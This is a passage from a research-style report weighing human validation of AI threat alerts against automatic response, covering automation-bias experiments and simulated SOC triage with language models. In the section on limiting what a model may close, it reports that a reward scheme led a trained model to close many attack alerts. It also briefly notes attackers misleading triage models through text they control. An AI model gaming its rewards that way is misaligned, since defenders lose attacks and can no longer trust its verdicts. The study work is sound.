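Part of the gap comes from how the rates are calculated. Holbrook and colleagues count reversals only when the robot disagreed, so their 58.3% and 67.3% are comparable with the rough estimates of one in ten for cadets and one in three for the public, rather than with 3.9% and 9.0%. The gap is still large on that comparison.

The most likely reason is that participants in the aircraft task could see the evidence, while those in the drone task had to rely on memory. Even the civilians in the aircraft experiment, who had little skill at the task, resisted much more often than Holbrook's participants. But people can still follow a machine's errors when the evidence is visible. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 169 psychology students to classify simulated tissue samples by which of two colours covered more of the image.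 An AI label above the image was wrong for all ten samples of one type. Students who saw the label misclassified an average of 2.21 of these ten, compared with 0.69 for students who did not. In a later experiment, people who had worked with the faulty AI kept making the same errors without it. An organisation's staff may therefore keep repeating a faulty detector's errors after it is switched off.

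Participants in the aircraft experiment also knew how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. Holbrook's participants had only the robot's own statement that it could make mistakes, and the talking robots argued back when people disagreed. The samples differed too, but professional experience does not reliably protect people from wrong advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. More experienced radiologists did better but were still badly misled.

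These experiments did not vary the evidence, the testing history and the participants separately, so nobody can say how much each contributed. They suggest the same validation rule could work very differently in different settings. A police officer who can see the suspected drone through binoculars is in a position like the cadets', while an analyst who receives a risk score without access to the underlying login records is closer to Holbrook's students.

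### When a person and a machine do better together

A person who checks an AI's calls can introduce new errors as well as catch existing ones, so the check may not be worthwhile. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (g = −0.23). This second gap was slightly larger (g = −0.27) in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as they do with a threat alert.

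The result depended mainly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made performance worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine.

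Another explanation is how people combine two opinions. In *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) asked 89 people to estimate the mix of two colours, showed them a machine's estimate and let them revise their own. A simple averaging model described their behaviour best. If the person's and the machine's errors are independent, neither tends to guess too high or too low, and the person goes exactly halfway, the average is better than the machine's estimate only when the person's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the machine's. Above that, the person makes the result worse. A reviewer can't average "threat" and "no threat", but one who gives equal weight to a weaker opinion has a similar problem.

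An October 2026 update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. The update also left out simple classifiers and rule-based aids, which makes it less relevant to many existing alarm systems. Results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This supports having an operator check flight plans, for example, instead of giving a second opinion on the same radar track.

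Neither meta-analysis settles whether a person should validate AI threat alerts, because the effects varied greatly between experiments and an overall performance score may not show how many errors were misses and how many were false actions.

### When real threats are rare

Most of these experiments used far more threats, or far more machine errors, than a real operator would meet. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In a search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1% (described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that airport screeners and trained radiologists show the same effect, and that researchers have found it hard to reduce. In baggage and cancer screening, real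 targets make up well below 1% of cases (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*).

For someone who validates alerts, the relevant figure is the detector's precision rather than the base rate, so a good detector helps by first filtering out most harmless events. Precision was 12% in the worked example. At 2%, the reviewer's conditions would be much closer to those in which people missed 30% of targets.

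If the reviewer in the worked example missed 30% of real alerts instead of 10%, the break-even cost ratio would fall from 68 to about 23, which strengthens the case for automatic action. People who expect few threats also tend to mistake fewer harmless things for threats, but this could not help much here because the reviewer already stops 95% of false alerts. A majority vote among several reviewers would not solve the problem either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) attributes the effect to a systematic bias, which does not average out as random mistakes do.

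Machine advice does not fully correct people's errors in matching faces. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave Londoners 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 showed two different people. Participants judged each pair, saw a face recognition system's verdict and judged the pair again. They knew that the system had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests, and it made no errors on these faces. Every participant overruled it at least once, so none matched its perfect score.

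### When most alerts are false

Reviewers may also dismiss a real alert because so many earlier ones were false, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) cites a simulated drone-control task in which operators complied less with automated alerts when the false alarm rate was high. The kind of false alarm also matters. In one experiment the paper describes, people lost trust in a machine that made mistakes on easy targets, even when it was perfect on difficult ones. In another, baggage screeners found more threats when the machine's false alarms involved objects that looked clearly different from real threats, so obvious false alarms may reduce trust but keep people alert.

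Driving experiments give no consistent rule for how many false alarms are too many. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both the more and the less reliable warnings. Some earlier simulator experiments found that drivers complied less when warnings were less reliable, while others found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. One found that false alarms had an advantage, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. Axelsson's assumption that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false is therefore too simple.

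*Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* notes that a warning given too early is more likely to prove false, because the danger may disappear before it arrives. If a system detects drones further out, more of them will turn away after the alert. Operators who learn from this to wait may lose some of the time that earlier detection gained them.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

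Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think a case through before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing the recommendation only on request. Research on medical images gives some support to both ideas. Computer marks do more harm when they appear with the image than when they appear after the reader's first decision, according to work cited in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people raised fewer false alarms when they called up the marks themselves than when the marks appeared automatically.

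However, participants in both the aircraft and drone experiments committed to an answer before they received any advice. The 8.3% of cadets' trials and the 58.3% of students' disagreements are therefore error rates with this remedy in place. In most real alert systems, the alert comes first and draws the operator's attention. An operator who sees "hostile" before looking at the track might follow wrong advice more often than the cadets did.

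Deciding first also does not stop people from overruling a good machine. Mueller and colleagues had participants decide first, and none did as well as the system. The procedure suits cases where a person can spot the machine's mistakes and has time to decide twice. There may be time for that with a suspicious login, but hardly with a drone whose operator has 25 seconds.

Designers can also change how the machine presents its advice. In Mueller's experiments, people were equally accurate whether they saw a similarity score or only "match" or "mismatch", but those who saw only the verdict were overconfident about difficult pairs. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly improved the combined performance of people and AI. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but this does not show that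 explanations help people outperform the AI.

Because threats are rare, airports insert fake weapons into baggage X-rays so that screeners see weapons more often, and they often use a second screener, according to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. A SOC could plant harmless test intrusions among its alerts, though each would take up an analyst's time. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes experiments in which people missed fewer rare targets when they worked in pairs or could correct their last answer. In a SOC, correcting an answer helps only if the response to the alert can be undone.

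### Stakes, crews and quiet shifts

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and earned cadets at most 0.1% of their course points. Holbrook's team showed participants pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike causes, and most said they took the task seriously, but no one could die. Real responsibility might make people check more carefully. It might also make them more likely to follow the machine, because an officer may find it easier to defend a decision that agreed with the system.

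Participants also worked alone, whereas an air-defence decision usually involves a crew. A second person can catch a mistake, but crew members can also persuade each other of one, as happened when a US warship shot down an airliner in 1988 despite correct information from the ship's combat system. Trials with working security analysts are closer to normal conditions, at least for cyber alerts.

Experiments also often leave out fatigue. Smith and colleagues did test it, by having 36 active-duty military personnel search sonar images for underwater threats while staying awake for more than 24 hours. An imperfect machine highlighted possible targets. Detection accuracy held steady as people grew tired, but they trusted the machine less, and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. This matters in practice because commanders use those confidence ratings to decide what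 to send to investigate. The experiment cannot show that the machine protected people from the effects of fatigue, since they worked without it only while they were still alert. It also does not reproduce weeks of shifts in which nothing happens.

Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment also could not measure how often people overlook a threat because no alert flagged it. Every recommendation named the aircraft as friendly or enemy, and participants could not revise their answer in rounds with no recommendation.

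The most important limitation for the case for human validation is that participants in the aircraft and drone experiments had no useful information beyond the images. They could not call the pilot by radio, look up a flight plan or ask a neighbouring unit whether it had aircraft in the area. The experiments therefore measure how well people recheck a machine's perception, but barely test contextual judgement. A better test would compare crews with a working radio and a flight schedule to crews with only the radar picture.

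## Controlled tests of cyber alert triage

In tests of cyber triage, an analyst or a program can usually search for evidence beyond the alert, unlike in the aircraft and drone experiments. Most of these tests measure either software alone or analysts with an AI assistant. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing human validation with automatic response, but its network and human reviewer were both simulated.

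### Reviewing every alert or acting at once

Canale built a simulated company with 200 employees and a data centre, modelled on public descriptions of Google's systems. It generates about 415,000 log events a day. He added 26 types of attack, such as an insider abusing emergency access or a service sending data to an unfamiliar destination. He also added harmless activity that looks similar, such as an engineer using the same emergency access during a real outage.

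The comparison covers 73 attacks over a day and a half. Detection software combined weak signals about the same person, device or service and raised 114 alerts, of which 65 were real. Those 65 alerts covered only 39 of the attacks, so neither a person nor a machine had a chance to respond to the other 34.

One policy required a person to review every alert before any containment. The other used a language model to judge each alert malicious, benign or in need of review, and to give a confidence between 0 and 1. The system immediately isolated the suspected account or machine if the model judged the alert malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8. It closed alerts judged benign, and a person reviewed the rest.

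| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |
| Wrongful actions a day | Not reported | 2 of 16 |

The wrongful actions affected innocent users, such as an engineer dealing with an incident. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced the actions to 14 a day and the wrongful ones to 1.3. Over the day and a half, there were 21 actions instead of 24, and two wrongful ones instead of three. The stricter policy therefore prevented one mistake but also two correct actions, though such small counts could easily differ in another run.

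Automation contained fewer attacks mainly because the model could also close alerts it judged benign, and no person then looked at them. When Canale had two of Google's Gemini models triage the same alerts, their benign verdicts left 12 and 17 of the 39 detected attacks with no open alert, which is close to the 15-attack gap between the two policies. Automatic dismissal seems to have done more harm than automatic action. A policy that contained the confident cases at once but sent all other alerts to a person might have kept much of the speed without losing those attacks. Canale did not test this policy, which would have needed about 60 reviews a day instead of 6.

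The simulated reviewer responds with delays that reflect working hours, but has no stated error rate. Canale also does not explain why this reviewer contained 32 attacks rather than all 39. Real reviewers would do worse. If they wrongly dismissed 10% of the 32 attacks, they would contain about 29. If they dismissed 30%, the miss rate in the rare-target search experiment, they would contain about 22. Human review would do as badly as automation only if reviewers dismissed almost half of the 32 attacks.

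The advantage of human review is less certain for wrongful actions. The detection software raised about 33 false alerts a day. A reviewer who wrongly confirmed 5% of them, the rate used in the earlier worked example, would cause 1.6 wrongful actions a day. That is close to the 2 a day under automatic containment and slightly more than the 1.3 under the stricter policy.

The difference of about 20 minutes is also hard to interpret. Each median covers only the attacks contained under that policy, and the 17 contained under automation may have been the easier ones. The models needed only one to six seconds per alert. Much of the delay came earlier, because the detection software took a median of four minutes after an attack's first event to raise an alert, so faster detection would shorten the delay under either policy.

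### When a model can close any alert

In Canale's triage tests, the model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it. It also received background facts such as a person's role, usual working hours and on-call status. A benign verdict with confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

The two models removed about 90% of the false positives. The smaller one, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, cut them from 32.7 a day to 2.7, and Gemini 4 cut them to 3.3. However, flash-lite also removed 44% of the detected attacks, and Gemini 4 removed 31%. Recall, the share of all attacks that reached an analyst, fell from 53% to 30% with flash-lite and to 37% with Gemini 4.

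Flash-lite removed 2.6 false alerts for every attack it missed, and Gemini 4 removed 3.7. This is worthwhile only if missing an attack is less than about three or four times as bad as reviewing a false alert, and few organisations would accept that weighting. As in the earlier worked example, the ratio depends on how common attacks are. With a hundred times fewer attacks and the same error rates, the models would remove several hundred false alerts for each attack missed.

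Removing the background facts cut flash-lite's recall from 30% to 21% without reducing false positives. Good records of who works where and when therefore improve a model's contextual judgement.

### Limiting in advance what a model may close

Canale's recommended design uses fixed rules to decide which alerts the model may handle:

1. Rare and severe signals, such as a program trying to break out of its isolated environment, go straight to an analyst.
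2. The system combines the remaining signals into a risk score between 0 and 1 for each person, device or service. Some of the risk also passes along known links, for example from a laptop to its owner. A score of 0.7 or more can raise an alert if a second signal supports it or one signal is strong enough.
3. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go to an analyst without passing through the model.
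4. Gemini 4 judges the other alerts. It may close one only if its verdict is benign with a confidence of at least 0.9, and an analyst receives everything else.

In this mixed design, the system closes some lower-risk alerts on its own. A person is involved in every response, and the model cannot isolate an account or a machine.

Canale tested the design on three simulated two-day periods containing 209 attacks, of which the detection software found 127. Fixed rules sent 102 of these to analysts whatever the model's verdict, so the verdict affected only the other 25. The model missed none of those 25 and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Zero errors in 25 cases is compatible with a true error rate of about one in nine, so this result is not strong evidence of safety. On three new periods, which Canale generated after settling the design, the model missed 4 of the 23 attacks that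 depended on its verdict. Gemini 4 can also give different verdicts on the same alert.

| Design | Attacks detected | Detected attacks lost by the model | False positives a day, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-lite may close any alert | 39 of 73 | 17 | 32.7 → 2.7 |
| Gemini 4 may close any alert | 39 of 73 | 12 | 32.7 → 3.3 |
| Same, with risk passed along links | 127 of 209 | 4 | 17.8 → 3.3 |
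| Mixed design | 127 of 209 | 0 | 17.8 → 5.8 |
| Mixed design on fresh data | 128 of 216 | 4 | 20.0 → 5.8 |

Most of the improvement came from better detection rather than from the limits on closing alerts. When risk passes along links, one attack usually raises several alerts, on the laptop, its owner and the service they used. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. With linked signals and no limits, it lost only 4 of 127 attacks. The limits prevented those four losses but added about 2.5 false positives a day. Better detection also gave analysts more to read, as Canale's system opened 4.3 investigation files for each detected attack with the links, compared with 2.2 without them.

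A limit based on the model's confidence also works only if that confidence indicates how likely the model is to be right. Canale trained small models that an organisation could run on its own computers, and they gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer. One of them missed 15 of the 25 attacks it could decide. A version trained for longer missed none, but left 10.2 false positives a day. The confidence limit never stopped these models from closing an alert, so only the fixed rules on severity and risk kept them from closing alerts for real attacks.

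Training can also push a model towards closing too much. In one method, Canale gave a small model 1 point for closing a false alert and 0 for sending it to a person. Closing an attack cost 1 point, and sending an attack to a person earned 0.5. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, the average rewards are:

reward for closing = (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

reward for sending to a person = 0.5p

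Closing therefore yields the higher expected reward whenever p is below 40%, far above the earlier threshold of 9%, which applied when a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm. In four training runs with these rewards, the model came to close 57–86% of the alerts about attack types absent from its training, up from 36% beforehand. The rewards are a plausible cause, but Canale could not confirm this. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger reduced these closures in one run and slightly increased them in another.

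Such limits also offer some protection against attackers who try to mislead a triage model through text they control. The limits don't help detect attacks that never raise an alert. In the first three periods, the mixed design found 88% of attacks of the types that Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 17% of attacks of other types.

### Language-model agents that search for evidence

Canale's model mostly judged evidence that the system had already collected. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested whether an agent can find the evidence itself, as an analyst has to. They replayed logs of a four-day attack on a test network and selected 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to the attack. For each alert, an agent searched the logs and then closed the alert or escalated it to an analyst.

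Researchers compared five common agent designs, all running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The best design missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. The best was also the simplest: it ran a few searches and made one decision. Designs that told the model to review its own conclusion did worse. In one of them, self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. Self-review by the same model is therefore a poor substitute for independent validation.

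Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found some. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour, but the agents tended to close the alert anyway.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. One agent searches the logs and proposes a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides or requests more evidence. The system missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 230 alerts to analysts, 18.4% of the total, and only 12 were false alarms. Each alert took an average of 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

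The debate between agents may not be the main reason for the improvement. On a subset of 300 alerts, the searching agent alone caught 93% of the attack alerts, the same share as the full system. The extra agents mainly reduced false positives. Better searching and stricter conditions for closing an alert seem to have done more to reduce missed attacks.

Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two similar kinds of automated website scan, for hidden pages or known weaknesses. Of the other five, the system missed all three about scans for network services and one of the two about gaining administrator rights, but five alerts are too few for a reliable rate. In a second attack scenario with more varied activity, the system caught 95% of the attack alerts, although there were only about 20.

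*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports better results with newer models. GPT-5 correctly classified 98 of 100 alerts in one dataset and 34 of 35 in another. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 96 and 31 right. The smaller set contained only five attacks, and each model missed one, so both had a miss rate of 20%, even though GPT-5's accuracy was 97%. As Tsegai and colleagues point out, those agents received a file of relevant network traffic with each alert. This made the task easier in an important respect, since they did not have to work out where to look.

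### Analysts with and without an AI agent

Unlike these tests, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) included real analysts. It evaluated an AI investigation product made by Dropzone AI, which commissioned the study. The trial randomly assigned 148 security professionals to work with or without the product, according to Dropzone AI. Participants investigated two simulated alerts, one about an Amazon cloud storage bucket and one about failed logins to a Microsoft account system. Those without the product used standard Amazon and Microsoft security tools.

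In the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue*, analysts with an AI agent finished 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate. The completeness of investigations usually fell from one scenario to the next, but only half as much with AI support. Afterwards, 94% of participants had a more positive view of AI in cybersecurity.

Random assignment makes it likely that the product caused the gains, at least on these two alerts. Having many participants does not make up for testing so few alerts, because an agent that happens to suit both would look good however many people used it. Dropzone AI (2025) called the study "independent", although the vendor paid for the trial and published the report jointly with the Alliance. A trial by someone with no product to sell would carry more weight, though the vendor's involvement does not make these results wrong.

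The trial also addresses a narrower question than whether a person should validate alerts. Both alerts had already passed an initial triage, and the study concerned cases "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding", according to the report quoted in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). It did not test how many false alerts the agent would filter out or how many real ones it would close. It also did not compare the assisted analysts with the agent working alone, so it cannot show whether the analysts improved on the agent's verdicts.

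### From test data to a live network

Attacks are far more common in these tests than in real organisations. Canale's two-day periods contain about 49 attacks a day for 200 employees, but a company of that size might face one serious intrusion a month. At 5.8 false positives a day, its analysts would then see about 174 false alerts for every attack, and people miss targets more often when they are rare. In the test of the system by Tsegai and colleagues, 18% of all alerts came from an attack, and 95% of the alerts the system escalated were real. With the same error rates and one real alert in 1,000, only about 8% of escalated alerts would be real.

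Real logs are also less complete than those of Canale's simulated company, which cover every system and identify each device's owner. Canale also ran his detection software on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include planted break-ins. With a limit of ten false positives a day, the software raised only one correct alert, which covered 19 of the 169 break-in cases. The dataset contains only one type of log, so the software had little to combine.

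Such data are scarce. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, had to test their language-model system with one invented alert and two half-hour sets of recorded logs. Recorded logs also leave out much of the context that analysts use. An agent tested on them cannot phone the employee involved, and Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some alerts stay ambiguous without information such as account roles or approved maintenance.

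When Canale multiplied the people and traffic in his simulation by ten, computing costs per event hardly changed. But one of his better detection systems found only 32% of attacks within the limit of ten false positives a day, down from 62%. More computers can process the extra events, but the same analysts have to pick out each attack from ten times as much harmless activity.

A live SOC would also struggle to count the attacks its model wrongly closes. Checking a random sample of closed alerts helps only if the sample is large. If one closed alert in 1,000 is a real attack, analysts would have to examine about 3,000, without making any mistakes, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Planted attacks can test the model with less work, provided they include types that nobody used to tune the system.

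These tests also do not measure how much harm a wrongful action does. Canale counts wrongly isolating an engineer's laptop as one error, the same as wrongly isolating a server that a hospital or an allied government depends on. Two investigations in one sitting also cannot show whether analysts stop checking a reliable agent after several months.

Live deployments could supply some of the missing evidence, but their operators do not always publish it. Google has disclosed how many alerts its triage agent handles and how much time it says the agent saves, but TechInformed notes that the announcement includes no false positive rates and few details about when containment needs human approval.

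## Field records from cyber defence teams

In Canale's simulation, human reviewers took a median of 28.7 minutes to contain an attack. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly real intruders spread. Most of the evidence on that speed comes from security companies that investigate break-ins for their customers.

### How fast intruders move

The best-known measure is breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to a second machine. A SOC that acts before breakout has one machine or account to clean up instead of many. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to break out in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. Columbus (2026) writes in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* that the average was 48 minutes in the company's previous annual report and 1 hour 58 minutes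 in its 2018 report. A few slow intrusions can raise an average considerably, so the typical breakout may be faster than 29 minutes.

Other companies publish medians for other stages of an attack. Tech Economy reports that in more than 600 incidents studied by the security company Sophos, intruders took a median of 3.4 hours to reach the Active Directory server. That server manages an organisation's accounts and permissions, so an intruder who controls it can get into almost any of the organisation's systems.

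Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between a break-in and the first criminal group handing its access to a second has fallen to 22 seconds, from more than eight hours in 2022. The handover is almost immediate because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. The second group still has to spread through the network, and Help Net Security reports that the pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Even so, Mandiant warns that a "minor" alert can now turn into a major compromise very quickly, which is a problem for any SOC that leaves its minor alerts until last.

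| Interval | Time | Kind of figure | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access to a second machine | 29 minutes | Average (fastest: 27 seconds) | CrowdStrike |
| First access to the Active Directory server | 3.4 hours | Median | Sophos |
| First access to handover | 22 seconds | Median, in 9% of cases | Mandiant |
| First access to data theft | 72 minutes | Fastest cases only | Palo Alto Networks |
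| Break-in to detection | 3 days | Median | Sophos |
| Break-in to detection | 14 days | Median | Mandiant |

Every company in the table sells protection against intruders, so they all benefit if attacks look fast. Their customers are not a random sample of organisations, which may explain some of the differences.

The last two rows, from MEA Tech Watch's *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026* (2026) and Mandiant, show that intruders often stay hidden for days. Long espionage operations and North Korean IT workers who got jobs under false pretences helped raise Mandiant's figure from 11 days to 14. During this time there may be no alerts at all, or only alerts that nobody has recognised as important. Automatic containment can help when alerts have been overlooked, but not when there are none.

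AI agents have made some attacks faster in 2026. A CrowdStrike executive told Columbus that human attackers enter dozens of commands an hour, while AI agents enter about 1,500. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, an agent switched methods 29 seconds after the network's defences blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later it had extracted five password hashes (scrambled versions of stored passwords) from the server that controls the accounts. Amazon recorded another agent completing an attack on a decoy system in 12 minutes and 42 seconds.

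These are individual cases, and a decoy is built to be attacked. Microsoft claims more broadly in its 2026 annual report that AI has cut the time attackers take to steal passwords and data and to spread between machines from "days to minutes" (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*). That range is too vague to compare with a response time. Human operators still carry out most of the attacks that Rapid7, another security company, tracks. But CrowdStrike recorded three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first, so the 2025 averages probably overstate the time defenders have now.

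### How long people take to respond

CrowdStrike used to recommend detecting an intrusion within one minute, investigating it within 10 and fixing it within 60, a rule that a company executive now calls "kind of dead". A team that used the full allowance at each stage would finish after 71 minutes, long after the average breakout.

Independent measurements of human response are scarce. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe working as entry-level analysts in a university SOC. They timed themselves handling each of eight real alerts both manually and with an AI agent that searched the logs and drafted a report. Manual triage took 9 to 18 minutes, averaging about 13. With the agent, the average was 8.5 minutes.

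The second attempt at each alert was easier because the researcher already knew the case, so the first attempts give a fairer comparison of times. On those attempts, the researcher took an average of 16 minutes for the four alerts handled manually and 10 minutes for the four handled with the agent. With so few alerts, the size of the saving is uncertain.

If an analyst starts at once, 16 minutes fits within an average breakout time of 29 minutes, with 13 minutes left for detection and containment. But alerts usually have to wait. Under the same queueing assumptions as before, if an analyst is busy 80% of the time and spends 13 minutes on each alert, the average wait is 52 minutes. Analysts can handle urgent alerts first, but only if something has already marked them as urgent.

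The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a non-profit run by volunteers, published its detection and response times after AI agents attacked it in September 2026. According to Columbus, the institute detected the attack in 19 minutes, then took 19 hours to mount its first response and another nine to contain the intruder. The volunteers had to assemble in person, so a SOC with staff on duty all night should do much better. Still, nearly all of the delay came after detection, while people gathered, planned and carried out the response. Judging the alert faster would have saved little of that time, but isolating the affected server immediately might have saved most of a day.

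AI investigations can also be slow. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent that looks for attack activity that earlier alerts missed. The agent takes a median of 28 minutes per incident, longer than any of the eight manual triages at the university. On average, it spends 89% of its running time collecting and organising logs. The two tasks differ because the agent searches far more records, but a 28-minute investigation would often finish too late to stop a breakout.

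### Alerts that nobody investigates

*AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), published by the training organisation SANS, reports that enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many leave nearly half of them uninvestigated. It also cites the SANS 2025 survey of security operations centres (SOCs), in which two-thirds of teams could not keep pace. At 13 minutes each, 3,000 alerts would take 650 hours a day, or about 80 analysts working full eight-hour shifts.

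Microsoft counts incidents, which are groups of related alerts. Freitas and Gharib report that Microsoft's internal measurements showed up to 232 incidents a day in an organisation, 51% of which nobody resolved. An analyst may have investigated an unresolved incident and moved on without closing it, so the similar percentages in the two sources do not confirm each other. The lower count does show the benefit of grouping. Even if an incident took twice as long to examine as a single alert, 232 of them would need about 13 analysts instead of 80.

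An uninvestigated alert does harm only if it is real, and very few are. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, a SOC with 3,000 alerts a day would get one real alert every three or four days, and analysts who skipped half of all alerts at random would miss about half of the real ones.

This precision is far below the 12% in the earlier worked example, and neither arrangement works at this level. With the same reviewer, acting on every alert would make sense only if a miss were at least about 95,000 times as harmful as a false action. Reviewing every alert would take more than 2,000 hours of work for each real one. Software has to filter or combine alerts before a person or an automatic response can handle them sensibly.

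Analysts often describe nearly all of their alerts as false. They may mean that the software misread the data, for example by mistaking a harmless file for malware, or that it correctly detected something suspicious with an innocent explanation, such as an administrator copying thousands of files during a planned move. For the 2022 study *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed SOC practitioners, who attributed most of their false alarms to such legitimate activity.

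Both kinds count as false positives, but they need different remedies. Better detection software can reduce misreadings, but it can't recognise the administrator's file copying as harmless without access to the maintenance schedule. This is why contextual judgement matters so much in a SOC. Suppressing every alert of that type would be risky, because an intruder who has stolen the administrator's password would also copy files.

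According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts who face constant false alerts sometimes adopt blanket rules. Others look only at alerts their tools rate as severe, or rely too heavily on those ratings. In these cases a person formally validates the alerts, but the tool's rating largely determines which ones get any attention.

### What analysts asked an AI model for

*LLMs in the SOC* is a rare study of analysts using AI during live investigations. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% of the questions concerned computer commands, such as what an unfamiliar instruction in a log would do. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, and 11% concerned code.

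Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that the analysts preferred to get evidence and decide for themselves. That would be encouraging for human validation, since a reviewer who asks what a command does is less exposed to automation bias than one who asks whether to worry about it. But the answer can still be wrong or steer the analyst towards a conclusion.

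But the analysts also had good reason not to ask GPT-4 for verdicts. It had no access to the internet or to eSentire's internal systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential information. It could explain a command but could not check whether the employee who ran it was an administrator doing planned work. An analyst who understood this would reach the verdict themselves, whatever they thought of AI in general. The study therefore shows a sensible division of labour with that particular tool. It did not test whether people have better contextual judgement than a model with access to the same records.

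The participants were volunteers, 34 of whom used the model only lightly, while one submitted about 600 questions. Singh and colleagues did not measure the speed or accuracy of the investigations, so they could not tell whether the model improved decisions. One analyst stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, but others kept using it despite errors.

Newer agents can look up much of the missing context. The university's agent, for example, investigated an alert about a computer contacting a suspicious internet address. It found the traffic in two sets of logs, checked the address's reputation, traced the connection to a particular device and identified the owner. It concluded that malware had probably infected the device and recommended containment. Unlike analysts at eSentire, the analyst received a verdict without asking for one. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like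 a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, found that practitioners posting on Reddit up to September 2025 still rarely gave language models full control. It is still unknown how carefully analysts check a ready-made verdict after months of mostly correct ones.

Customers in 208 organisations graded 1,088 alerts from Microsoft's agent and judged 80.1% of them correct. However, the agent runs in tens of thousands of organisations, and the people who choose to grade alerts may not be typical. Its mistakes included flagging harmless work by administrators that resembled an attack, a kind of activity that human analysts also find difficult to judge.

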